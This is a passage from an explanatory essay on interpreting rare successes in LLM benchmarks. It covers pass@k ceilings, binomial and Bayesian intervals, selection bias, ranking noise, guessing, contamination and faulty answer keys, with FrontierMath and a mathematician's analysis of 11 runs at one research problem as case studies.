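| Runs per problem | Pass@k with half the problems at p = 0 | Pass@k with half the problems at p = 1/10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 32 | 46.1% | 46.3% |
| 1,000 | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| 10,000 | 49.8% | 81.4% |
| 100,000 | 49.9% | 99.9% |

After 32 runs, the two curves differ by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than one problem out of 290. Epoch's extra runs don't distinguish them either. If all ten retried problems had p = 1/10,000, there would still be a 90% chance that all 1,000 runs failed.

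In theory, true ceilings hardly exist. The sampling formula gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text, including a correct solution, has some chance of appearing. Brown and colleagues make this argument and named their paper after the monkeys who type at random until they produce Shakespeare. The argument fails when some settings make the software discard unlikely tokens before sampling, or when a correct solution doesn't fit within the token limit. Otherwise it is correct, but it gives no useful lower bound on p.

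In an example from Epoch AI, a solution takes ten steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right. This makes p 1/1,024, so the model needs about 709 runs for an even chance of solving the problem. Epoch would still count that problem as within reach. With 50 such steps, the model would need about 780 trillion runs. Both problems have p above zero and would very probably have gone unsolved in Epoch's 32 runs, but more runs could realistically solve only the first.

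A claim about a ceiling is therefore most useful when it comes with a number of runs. Epoch's data is good evidence that GPT-5 stays below 50% for the next few doublings in the number of runs, but no feasible number of runs could establish that it can never solve the other half. Either claim also applies only to a particular model and harness. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, a later OpenAI model, solved four problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier that no model had solved before.

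## What one success, or none, says about the underlying rate

A pass@k curve draws on every problem in a benchmark, but for a single problem testers have only the number of runs and successes. When those numbers are small, they are consistent with a wide range of success probabilities. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 11 runs, an observed rate of 9%. If its true success probability were 1%, it would still have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, and if it were 30%, it would have about the same chance of succeeding no more than once. The result therefore does little to distinguish between these two rates.

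### Intervals after one success or none

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes only success probabilities that would make the observed result very surprising. For one success in 11 runs, the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 41%. The lower limit is the success probability p at which the chance of at least one success is 2.5%, found by solving 1 − (1 − p)^11 = 0.025. The upper limit is the p at which the chance of at most one success is 2.5%, found by solving (1 − p)^11 + 11p(1 − p)^10 = 0.025. Over many tests, intervals computed this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time.

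Hariri and colleagues warn that the more common method, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on small samples. Here it gives −8% to 26%. After zero successes it gives an interval of zero width, which would imply that the model can never succeed, even if it has failed only a few times.

When every run fails, testers usually want only an upper limit on the underlying rate p, set at the value where n failures in a row have a 5% chance. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 100 failed runs, the limit is about 3%. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 2.3% for 128 failed runs and calls such problems "unreached" rather than "unsolvable".

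| Runs | Upper limit if none succeed | Rule of three | 95% interval if one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 53% | 75% | 0.6% to 81% |
| 11 | 24% | 27% | 0.2% to 41% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 9.4% | 0.08% to 16% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.003% to 0.6% |

If a model still has only one success after many more runs, both limits of the interval drop, but the upper limit stays about 200 times the lower one. Estimating the rate to within a factor of about two takes ten successes, or around 110 runs if the true rate is 9%.

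These intervals also assume that the testers fixed the number of runs in advance. If they had instead run the model until it first succeeded, and that happened on the 11th run, the upper limit would be 31% instead of 41%. A report of one success in 11 runs is therefore easier to interpret if it includes the testers' rule for when to stop.

### Zero or one in a thousand

An upper limit of 3% is far from showing that the model can't solve the problem. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, where the success probability is 1/1,024, the model has a 50% chance of failing 709 runs in a row. A model with no chance of success would be only twice as likely to fail all 709, and only 1.1 times as likely to fail 100 in a row. By the rule of three, testers need about 3/p runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the success probability is p, which here means more than 3,000 runs.

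The example also shows how strongly the success probability depends on reliability at each step. If the model gets each step right 40% of the time rather than 50%, it solves the problem about once in 9,500 runs. At 60% it succeeds about once in 165 runs, at 80% once in 9, and at 90% once in 3. A modest improvement per step can turn a problem that looks impossible into one the model solves regularly.

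If the ten-step model is right, even a low success count narrows the range of plausible reliability per step. One success in 11 runs is compatible with a reliability of 54% to 92% per step, and no success in 100 runs is compatible with anything up to 70%. Epoch AI calls the model crude, and it is, because the steps in real solutions differ in difficulty and an AI can sometimes correct its own mistakes.

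Testers can get a tighter limit by pooling problems, but only on the average success probability. In Epoch AI's retest of GPT-5, the 100 failed runs on each of ten problems imply a success probability of at most about 3% for each problem and about 0.3% for the average of the ten. One problem could still have a success probability of 2% if the others were near zero.

### Problems picked because of a success

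If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems in a single run, and gets ten runs at each, it will solve about ten problems, almost all of them just once. Each problem solved once has an observed rate of 10%, a hundred times the true rate. No solved problem can have a lower observed rate, because one success in ten runs is already 10%. In general, if every problem has a true success rate of p and testers look only at problems with at least one success in n runs, the observed rate averages p / (1 − (1 − p)^n) instead of p.

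The exact interval doesn't correct for this. For one success in ten runs, it goes from 0.25% to 45%, so it misses the true value of 0.1% on all of these problems. The 95% guarantee holds across the whole benchmark, because the intervals for the other 990 or so problems contain the true value, but it doesn't hold for a group of problems selected by their results.

If the testers now give the ten solved problems ten fresh runs each, they have a 90% chance of seeing no success at all. The model would seem to have lost an ability even though it hadn't changed. This is regression to the mean, in which a group chosen for an extreme result tends to have a less extreme one the next time.

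When testers choose a problem because a model solved it once, they can avoid bias by estimating the success rate from fresh runs alone. If the model solved the problem once in 11 runs and then fails 100 fresh ones, the fresh runs put its success probability below about 3%. Pooling all 111 runs would give 0.9%, but pooling overestimates the rate on average because it includes the success that led the testers to choose the problem. The first success still proves that the probability isn't zero, provided the answer was correct.

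The correction is sometimes small. Model C from the previous section has success probabilities that vary widely around an average of 10%. With ten runs per problem, the problems it solves at least once have an average observed rate of 27% and an average true rate of 24%. Most of its successes come from problems it can solve fairly often, so few are flukes. The bias is worst when almost all the problems are nearly impossible for the model, which is also when a single success attracts the most attention.

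Studies of self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers, often count the previously unsolved problems that the trained model solves as evidence that training added something. As a control, Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B twice without this training, using 60 problems from the AIME contest and 128 runs per problem. The model failed every run on 25 problems in the first test. In the second, it solved 7 of those 25 (28%), each with exactly one correct run in 128. The usual count would have treated these 7 problems as gains, even though the model had not been trained between tests.

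A model can fail a problem in all 128 runs of one test and solve it at least once in a second test of the same size, even if its success rate hasn't changed. This illusion of improvement is most likely when the success rate is about 1 in 185 per run, which gives the model an even chance of solving the problem at least once in each test. The chance of failing the first test and succeeding in the second is then one in four.

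Requiring two correct runs instead of one removed all seven false gains, but that was also luck. The project contained eleven tests of the untrained model, which allowed 110 ordered comparisons of the model with itself. Across these comparisons, false gains averaged 18% with a threshold of one correct run and 6% with a threshold of two, and they nearly vanished only with a threshold of five. One self-training method showed a 32% gain with the one-run threshold, well within the 0% to 36% range that the untrained model produced. Training on a stronger model's answers produced gains of 55% to 67%, which chance could not explain.

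Xu and colleagues pooled eleven tests into a baseline of 1,408 runs per problem and compared each trained model's success count with that baseline. Ten problems still had no successes in the pooled runs, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.2% on the pass rate for each.

### Problems kept because models failed them

Benchmark builders often select in the opposite direction, keeping only problems that current models get wrong. Suppose a model solves half of the candidate problems 50% of the time and never solves the other half. The builders run the model once on each problem and discard those it solves. A third of the remaining problems are ones it solves half the time, so it scores about 17% on a second try. The rise from zero is no sign of progress, because the builders kept only problems the model had just failed. The 17% is a fair estimate for the problems in the benchmark,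 but it is lower than the model's 25% on the original candidates.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, this way. They accepted a question for human review only if several leading models failed it or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. On the final set, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. They attribute the nonzero scores to noise, since a model can guess correctly on one try and not on another, and caution that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

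That warning is sound for gaps like the one between GPT-4o and Grok 2, which scored 3.0%, because the difference is only about eight questions, well within the variation of a single run. It is less convincing for o1's lead of more than five points over GPT-4o, which is far too large to be sampling noise. Still, that lead may not reflect better reasoning. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, mostly with few enough options that blind guessing could earn several points, and the filter removed questions on which the tested models had guessed well.

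This kind of filter also affects models unequally. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, analyses benchmarks that keep a question if only a few models in a panel answer it correctly. Suppose a panel has four models and the builders keep questions that at most one of them solves. Model A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three has solved the question. The question then stays if A fails and is removed if A succeeds. Counting A's result can therefore lower its score on the final benchmark but never raise it. An outside model with the same ability doesn't have this disadvantage.

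Li's proof covers the case where A's score uses the same answers as its vote. Because some of the failures that kept questions in the test were bad luck, fresh runs should weaken the effect, but they may not remove it. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, Li found that the penalty carried over when the panel models answered prompts in a different format. When models from one family made up half of the panel, other models from that family were also at a modest disadvantage.

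MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, used a stricter filter for Apex, a set of 12 contest problems from 2025. A problem qualified only if Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM 4.5 each failed all four attempts (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, *Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026). Another 48 problems, on which at least one attempt failed, went into a companion set called Apex Shortlist.

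Sixteen failures are still weak evidence that a problem is out of reach. If each of the four models had a 10% chance of solving a problem per attempt, the problem would have a 19% chance of getting into Apex. On a retest, each model would solve about 10% of such problems without having improved. But selection can't explain why the best score on Apex has since reached 80%, because a problem that all four original models solved half the time would have had only a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting in.

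Selecting problems that models fail also selects broken problems, because no model can reliably match a wrong answer key. Apex still had 24 problems at a late stage, but Dekoninck and colleagues cut it to 12 after closer checking, concluding that half of the questions had some flaw that made them unsolvable by the best models. This can happen even when the source has few errors. If 5% of 1,000 candidates are faulty and models fail completely on about 5% of the sound ones, the filter keeps roughly 50 of each.

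### A Bayesian estimate

The exact interval uses only the runs on one problem. A Bayesian estimate also uses a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each success probability was before the test. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed result gives the posterior, the updated distribution. Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian method.

Their default prior is uniform, so that every success probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. The probability of getting c successes in n runs is proportional to p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c), and with a uniform prior the posterior has exactly this shape. It is a Beta distribution with α = c + 1 and β = n − c + 1, and its average is

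(c + 1) / (n + 2)

If all values of the success probability p are treated as equally likely beforehand, one success in 11 runs gives a posterior proportional to p × (1 − p)^10. Its average is 2/13, or 15%, which is the observed rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and 95% of it lies between 2% and 38%. If the prior is right, the success probability has a 95% chance of being in that range, which isn't true of the exact confidence interval.

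For a whole benchmark, Hariri and colleagues average the estimates over the problems and derive an exact formula for the uncertainty. The method also handles more than two outcomes, so testers can give partial credit or count refusals separately. With equal numbers of runs, it ranks models in the same order as the pass rate, because (c + 1)/(n + 2) rises linearly with c/n. It therefore can't distinguish models A and B either.

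The uniform prior is a poor assumption when successes are rare. It makes a success probability above 50% as likely as one below, which is wrong for a problem that almost every model fails. After ten straight failures, it implies a 48% chance that at least one of the next ten runs will succeed. With ten runs on each of 100 problems, it gives model A an average success probability of about 17%, with a 95% range of 15% to 18%, although the true figure is 10%. More runs reduce the bias, and with 80 per problem the estimate falls to 11%. Hariri and colleagues show how to convert the uncertainty back to the ordinary pass rate, which would give model A a range of 8% to 12%, better centred on the true figure.

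Testers can choose a more realistic prior by looking at the other problems in the benchmark, much as Kazdan and colleagues did to predict pass@k. After one success in 11 runs, a uniform prior gives an average success probability of 15%. A prior spread like model C's success probabilities gives 9%, and a prior for a much harder benchmark, where success probabilities average 1% (α = 0.1, β = 9.9), gives 5%. When the prior matches the true spread, these estimates are right on average, even for problems picked out for their results, because the prior already accounts for how common lucky successes are.

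Hariri and colleagues also used results from an earlier version of the same model as prior information. In simulations, a few earlier runs helped rank the new versions correctly when there were few new runs. With 16 earlier runs, the old results outweighed the new ones and made the ranking worse as more new runs came in.

### How often repeated runs change a ranking

A ranking averages over many problems, so much of the luck on individual problems cancels out, but the remaining luck can still reverse the order of two close models. Hariri and colleagues simulated two models with average success probabilities of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. The better model came out ahead 84% of the time with 80 runs per question, and reaching 95% took about 199 runs per question. They also ranked 20 real models on the 2025 AIME with 80 runs per question. Neighbouring models counted as tied when the difference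 between them was too uncertain, which left only 11 distinct ranks.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each whole test 30 times for each of 12 models and, separately, for each of ten reasoning strategies running on one small model. The six tasks ranged from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of comparisons between single runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%. Running each of the top two strategies once would therefore fail to show the better one ahead almost a quarter of the time. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, averaging five runs of each strategy would raise the 77% to about 95%.

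The scores varied about as much at temperature zero as at higher temperatures, so Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that random choice of tokens isn't the main cause. They describe token selection at temperature zero as fully deterministic, but on a shared server it usually isn't. When Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice at temperature zero on 200 problems, six answers changed from wrong to right and nine from right to wrong. In a further experiment, sending requests one at a time instead of 64 at once cut the share of changed verdicts from 8% to 2%. Much of the variation at temperature zero may therefore come from how servers batch requests.

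*ReasonBENCH* reports that differences between whole runs account for only about 1% of the variance in scores on individual items. This figure understates the importance of repetition because it covers only cases where an entire run goes better or worse than usual. A lucky answer to a single question falls into the unexplained remainder, which is about a quarter of the variance.

Smaller teams can't afford 30 runs. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) examined how much three runs help. They tested eight models on 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Three runs in each of these four conditions gave 12 single-run leaderboards. Ten of the 12 put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three runs. Averaging two runs removed about 83% of these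 reversals.

Ten out of 12 is less bad than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs, any of which could be in the wrong order. If each pair had a 6% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 82% of leaderboards would contain at least one error. However, each single run was also part of the three-run ranking used to judge it, so the two agree more often than they would if the reference were independent.

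The reversals didn't affect the larger differences. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues found that the same models differed significantly from Grok 4, the leader, after three runs as after one. Grok 4 averaged 79.7% and o3-mini 77.5%, a gap of about two problems that was not significant. Most other models scored far lower. The researchers also report that the standard error fell by only 5% from one run to three, and they describe this as roughly following the usual square-root law. That law predicts a fall of 42%, so the 5% figure is hard to interpret.

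Two runs have been recommended as a cost-effective default for leaderboards, but they are far too few to judge a single problem. A model that fails both could still have a success probability as high as 78% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound).

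## Lucky guesses, recalled answers and wrong answer keys

A benchmark counts a run as correct when the model's final answer matches the answer key. Usually that means the model solved the problem, but it may also have guessed, remembered the answer from its training data, or made two mistakes that cancelled out. These other explanations matter most when successes are rare. If the answer is a three-digit number, a model that gives it once in a thousand runs may only be guessing, but one that gives it in nine runs out of ten is not. Answer keys also contain mistakes, and when the key is wrong, a model gets no credit for solving the problem, however often it does so.

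### How often a guess is right

The guess rate is the chance that a grader accepts an answer the model produced without solving the problem. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The chance that eight blind guesses are all wrong is 0.75^8, or about 10%, so a program that picks options at random has a pass@8 of about 90%. A model whose true success probability on such a question is 10% does worse than blind guessing, probably because it favors one of the wrong options. An occasional correct answer to a multiple-choice question is therefore almost no evidence that the model can solve it.

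Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a 0.1% chance of being right. That is low enough to ignore in a pass rate but not in pass@k when k is large. A thousand blind guesses have a 63% chance of including the right number (1 − 0.999^1000). With 100 runs on each of a year's 30 problems, a guesser would solve about three of them at least once. A second success on the same problem is much stronger evidence against guessing, because in 100 runs a blind guesser has a 9.5% chance of at least one success on a given problem but only a 0.5% chance of at least two.

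If a model truly solves a problem with probability s and otherwise makes a guess that is right with probability g, its success probability is s + (1 − s)g. The share of its correct answers that are guesses is (1 − s)g divided by that sum. On an AIME problem with g = 0.1%, that share is about 1% for a model with s = 10%, but half for a model with s = 0.1%.

Real models guess some answers more often than others. Suppose a stuck model picks a number below 100 half of the time and a larger number the other half, guessing evenly within each range. Its guess rate is 0.5% on a problem whose answer is below 100, five times the rate for blind guessing, and about 0.06% on any other problem. If the contest's answers are spread evenly over all 1,000 numbers, the average guess rate is still 0.1%, but pass@1000 falls from 63% to 48% because half of the model's tries go to the same 100 numbers. If the answers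 cluster where the guesses do, both figures can be higher than for blind guessing.

Partial work can raise the guess rate much further. If a model correctly works out that an AIME answer is a multiple of 10 below 500, only 50 candidates remain. A random guess among them has a 2% chance of being right, and 100 independent guesses have an 87% chance of including the right answer. Whether that counts as luck depends partly on the definition, since narrowing the candidates took some mathematics.

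FrontierMath's large exact answers nearly eliminate lucky guesses. One of its public problems, as originally worded, had the answer 281,718,171,540, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Ten thousand blind guesses among the twelve-digit numbers would have about a 1 in 90 million chance of hitting it, and a model that could estimate the answer to within 1% would still have more than five billion candidates. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and it gets one point if the answer is correct and zero otherwise. This protection is weaker for any problem whose answer is 0 or 1, because a model that can't solve the problem is likely to guess those numbers.

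### Eleven runs at one research problem

The previous section's example of one success in 11 runs is also the result of a real test. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, the mathematician Naskręcki analysed 11 runs at a problem he had written for Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The problem is in arithmetic algebraic geometry, which uses geometry to study the whole-number solutions of equations and related questions. The answer is a large integer, the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects.

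Naskręcki doesn't name the model, but the description fits OpenAI's GPT-5.4. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch ran that model ten extra times on Tier 4 to measure its pass@10, and one of those runs solved Naskręcki's problem, which no model had solved before. The eleventh run is presumably the one from the original test. Every run started from scratch under the same conditions, could execute code, and used roughly 100,000 or more reasoning tokens.

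The official solution has seven steps, which Naskręcki describes only in general terms to avoid giving the method away. The table shows how many of the 11 runs found each step.

| Step | What the solver has to do | Runs that found it fully | Runs that found it partly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Identify a lower-dimensional structure | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | Determine a key numerical invariant of the objects | 7 | 4 |
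| 3 | Recognise that the objects belong to a special class | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | Derive explicit auxiliary objects | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | Express the count in terms of the auxiliary objects | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Determine which subsets satisfy the constraints | 3 | 4 |
| 7 | Use symmetry to simplify the final calculation | 1 | 1 |

Each run scores one point for each step it found fully and half a point for each step it found partly. Naskręcki's scores for the ten failed runs are slightly lower than this rule implies, so the next table shows both sets of scores.

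| Run | Naskręcki's score (out of 7) | Score by the rule | Answer submitted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Estimate, 6.8% too high |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Zero |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Zero |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Program, wrong |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | Program, wrong |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Program, wrong |
| 7 | 4 | 4.5 | Program, wrong |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | Estimate, 6.5% too high |
| 9 | 4.5 | 5 | Program, wrong |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | Estimate, 6.4% too high |
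| Final | 7 | 7 | Program, correct |

A result of 1 in 11 hides how much the ten failures differed. Run 9 found four steps fully and two partly, and missed only the symmetry argument at the end, while runs 2, 8 and 10 barely got past the opening. All 11 runs spent the first 20% to 30% of their tokens on that same opening, which consisted of identifying an algebraic structure, testing small cases by brute force and relating two ways of counting the solutions. The model can evidently do that part reliably.

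The wrong answers weren't random either. Three runs extrapolated from small cases, and their estimates were all 6.4% to 6.8% too high. Unrelated guesses would hardly ever agree so closely, so the three runs probably used the same flawed method. Naskręcki suspects a poor approximation of how many cases satisfy the problem's constraints. All three runs would probably have received full credit on a multiple-choice version with widely spaced options, although none of them had fully worked out any step.

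The two runs that submitted zero had noticed that one component of the answer vanishes and took this to mean that no cases satisfy the constraints. If the true answer had been zero, this mistake would have produced two successes in 11 runs, twice as many as the real solution did.

The correct run is very unlikely to have been a guess, since it produced a program that computes a large integer exactly. But the model called its answer "our best guess" in that run and wrote "I'm not fully confident". It couldn't execute the program on the full-sized case during the session, so it couldn't check the result directly. It expressed similar doubts in the failed runs, so its stated confidence would not have helped anyone find the right answer among the 11. A majority vote would also have failed, because zero appeared twice and the correct answer once.

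In Epoch AI's ten-step example from the earlier sections, a model gets each step right or wrong independently of the others. If the seven steps here were also independent, then at the rates of full discovery in the table, about one run in 93,000 would find them all. One success in 11 runs suggests that a run that finds some steps is more likely to find the others, perhaps because fully recognising the special class of objects in step 3 makes the rest much easier. This is a guess from one successful run, and someone who knows that a run ended in the right answer may also score its steps more generously.

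As Naskręcki emphasises, the runs collectively covered most of the solution, but only if you count the successful one. Only that run contains steps 3, 5 and 7 in full, so combining the best parts of the ten failures would still have left those three steps incomplete.

Naskręcki wrote the analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and some of its averages are wrong. The mean score of 3.4 for runs that submitted programs omits the correct run, and including it raises the mean to 4.0. The mean of 0.6 for the other runs omits run 3, and including it raises the mean to 1.0. Runs with programs therefore scored about four times as high as the others, not 5.7 times as Naskręcki reports. He suggests that writing code forces the model to reason more rigorously, but it's just as possible that the model had more to put into a program in runs where it understood the problem better. Outsiders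 can't check how he scored the individual steps because the mathematics is confidential.

### Reading the solutions behind correct answers

Naskręcki could judge the reasoning in each run because he knew the solution. In 2024, Brown and colleagues made a similar check on much easier problems, as part of their study with up to 10,000 runs per problem. They read 105 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to grade-school problems, all with final answers that matched the key, and judged the reasoning valid in more than 90% of them.

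Spurious successes were more common on problems that the model rarely solved. Brown and colleagues read 15 solutions to problems that the model solved in at most 10% of its runs. Eleven were valid and one was flawed. The other three all came from one problem with a wrong answer key, so the model had matched the key only by making a mistake. That makes four spurious successes out of 15, compared with five out of 90 on the problems that the model solved more often. A single faulty problem accounts for most of the difference, so I wouldn't rely on the exact numbers, but the guess-rate formula also predicts that accidents make up a larger share of a model's correct answers on problems it solves less often.

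The faulty problem also gave the smaller model a higher pass@k than Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a larger and better model. The smaller model sometimes gave the wrong answer listed in the key, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct never did in 10,000 runs.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that a model solved 15 of FrontierMath's 48 private, research-level Tier 4 problems. Several mathematicians gave its solutions mostly positive reviews, although some criticised a lack of precision. An imprecise solution is different from a lucky one. A model can get the right number without a proof by computing small cases, spotting a pattern and applying it to the full problem. FrontierMath gives full credit for such an answer. A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a run only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct.

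### Answers from memory

Language models learn from public text, which can include benchmark problems and their solutions. Researchers call this contamination. It can raise pass@k a lot while barely changing the pass rate, because a model may recall a solution in only a few of its runs. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 problems have leaked, and that a model can't solve any of them but recalls each answer in 5% of its runs. The leak adds one percentage point to pass@1 and almost 20 points to pass@100. On each leaked problem, the results look the same as those of a model with a weak but real ability to solve it.

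Wu, Zhang and colleagues tested for contamination in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open model, only the first 60% of the text of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of competition problems. The model reproduced the missing text word for word on more than half of the problems, and often gave the right answer too. Llama-3.1-8B completed fewer than 4% of them. On a set of problems newer than the Qwen model, Qwen's completion rate dropped to zero. Its correct answers on MATH-500, whether rare or common, are therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

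FrontierMath's problems are mostly unpublished, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to part of it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch holds out the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has all 290 private problems and the solutions to 237. An OpenAI model that had learned the solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has, which is simple to test.

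| Model and tier | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the held-out set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did much better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what a leak would cause. On Tiers 1–3, scores were lower on the held-out problems, but Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps statistically significant. These results are good evidence against a large leak, but they can't exclude a small one, because the held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier, which could hide its effect. Models from other companies have no access to the solutions, so comparing their scores on the same two groups of problems would help to distinguish a small leak from a difference in difficulty.

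Even when a problem is kept secret, its solution may already be in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but in a preliminary analysis Epoch AI concluded that it had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. Finding and applying an obscure paper is a useful research skill, but the author meant to test a different one.

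In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) take up the mathematician Terence Tao's idea that contamination is a matter of degree. At one end, a model reproduces an existing solution. Towards the other, it combines known results and techniques in a way that can be legitimate research. It can be hard to judge where a particular solution belongs. Their benchmark avoids the clearest form of contamination by using 68 questions that were still open in August 2026. A model has to settle each question with a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts, so it can't succeed by guessing a number. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems scored zero.

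Those successes can't be recalled solutions if the model's training data ends before August 2026. Later models could recall solutions, because people will publish and discuss any that are found. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* proposes removing problems solved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

### Correct answers that count as failures

When the answer key is wrong, a model can solve a problem in every run and still have a recorded success rate of zero. FrontierMath had many such problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. On 12 June, after a human review, Epoch released a second version. According to its list of changes, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4,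 and removed 5 from Tiers 1–3 and 7 from Tier 4. The changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%, six times Epoch's earlier estimate of 7%.

*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already pointed out that the first public sample problem made no sense as stated, and the problem's author agreed that it contained a nonsensical formula. In January 2026, Epoch AI had also found that a fault in its grader affected the scores on one Tier 4 problem. Regrading the old answers gave credit to GPT-5 Pro and to four versions of GPT-5.2. Epoch then corrected a misstated question in a second Tier 4 problem and reran every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

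The public problem with the answer 281,718,171,540 was a third case. Its statement contained an error, and several models had been giving that number, which was the right answer to the question as written. Chance can't explain different models giving the same twelve-digit "wrong" answer, so either the models share a mistake or the benchmark contains one. Agreement on a simple number is much weaker evidence of either, as the two runs that submitted zero for Naskręcki's problem show.

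Wrong answer keys have little visible effect on scores while models fail almost every problem. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, models solved less than 2% of it. If wrong keys had made 42% of the problems impossible to get right, a score of 2% would have meant 3.4% on the remaining problems, and models would still have failed nearly all of them. With the same errors, however, a perfect model would score only 58%.

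That changes how to read the GPT-5 results from October 2025, when pass@k flattened at about 46% after 32 runs. Errors affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3. If the private set had errors at the same rate, and GPT-5 could never get credit for a faulty problem, it had solved about 80% of the sound problems at least once. If faulty problems were no harder to get credit for than sound ones, the figure stays at 46%. The true figure is probably in between, since GPT-5 may still have been able to give the expected answer to some faulty problems. The earlier model in which GPT-5 never solves half of the benchmark still fits the curve, but faulty problems could account for most of that half.

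The faulty problems also weaken Epoch AI's retest, in which GPT-5 failed all 1,000 runs on ten of the 125 or so problems that no model had solved. If three quarters of the faulty problems were among those 125, about seven of the ten would have been faulty, and Epoch would have learned nothing about GPT-5 from more runs on them.

Epoch AI put the ceiling for all models together at 70% of the benchmark and attributed only a third of the remaining 30% to errors. But 43% of the problems had errors, so all of that 30% could have been faulty. The ceiling may still have been right for the benchmark as it was then graded, but it's no longer good evidence that those models couldn't solve some of the sound problems.

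Scores rose sharply on the corrected version. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro had set a record on the old version, with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of the corrected version, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Because these are different models, the increase reflects both stronger mathematical ability and corrected answer keys.

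OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a Tier 4 score of 35.4% on the old version, or 17 of 48 problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the same model about 75% on the new version, which has 41 private problems. The corrections can't explain all of that rise. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven of the removed problems, removing them would only lift its score from 35% to 41%. If it had also failed all 12 corrected problems before and now solved them all, it would reach 29 out of 41, or 71%. More realistically, it would solve the corrected problems about as often as it solved the sound ones, which gives 59%. The rest of the rise must come from luck or different test settings.

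Comparisons between models held up better than the scores. Epoch AI found similar rankings on both versions, which makes sense because every model that solves a problem with a wrong key is marked wrong. But wrong keys can still make it look as if a particular model can't solve a problem that it can. Finding out how many of GPT-5's failures were the model's mistakes, rather than errors in the benchmark, would require running GPT-5 again on the corrected problems.

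## Does a rare success show that the model has the capability?

Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 runs, the answer key is right, and a mathematician finds the solution sound. People can accept all this and still disagree about whether the model is able to solve the problem. Some of the disagreement is about facts, such as what went wrong in the other 99 runs. The rest is about the word "able", which can mean anything from having done something once to doing it on request.

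### From a correct answer to a capability

The argument from a rare success to a capability has three premises:

1. The model produced a correct answer.
2. Neither luck nor recall explains the answer.
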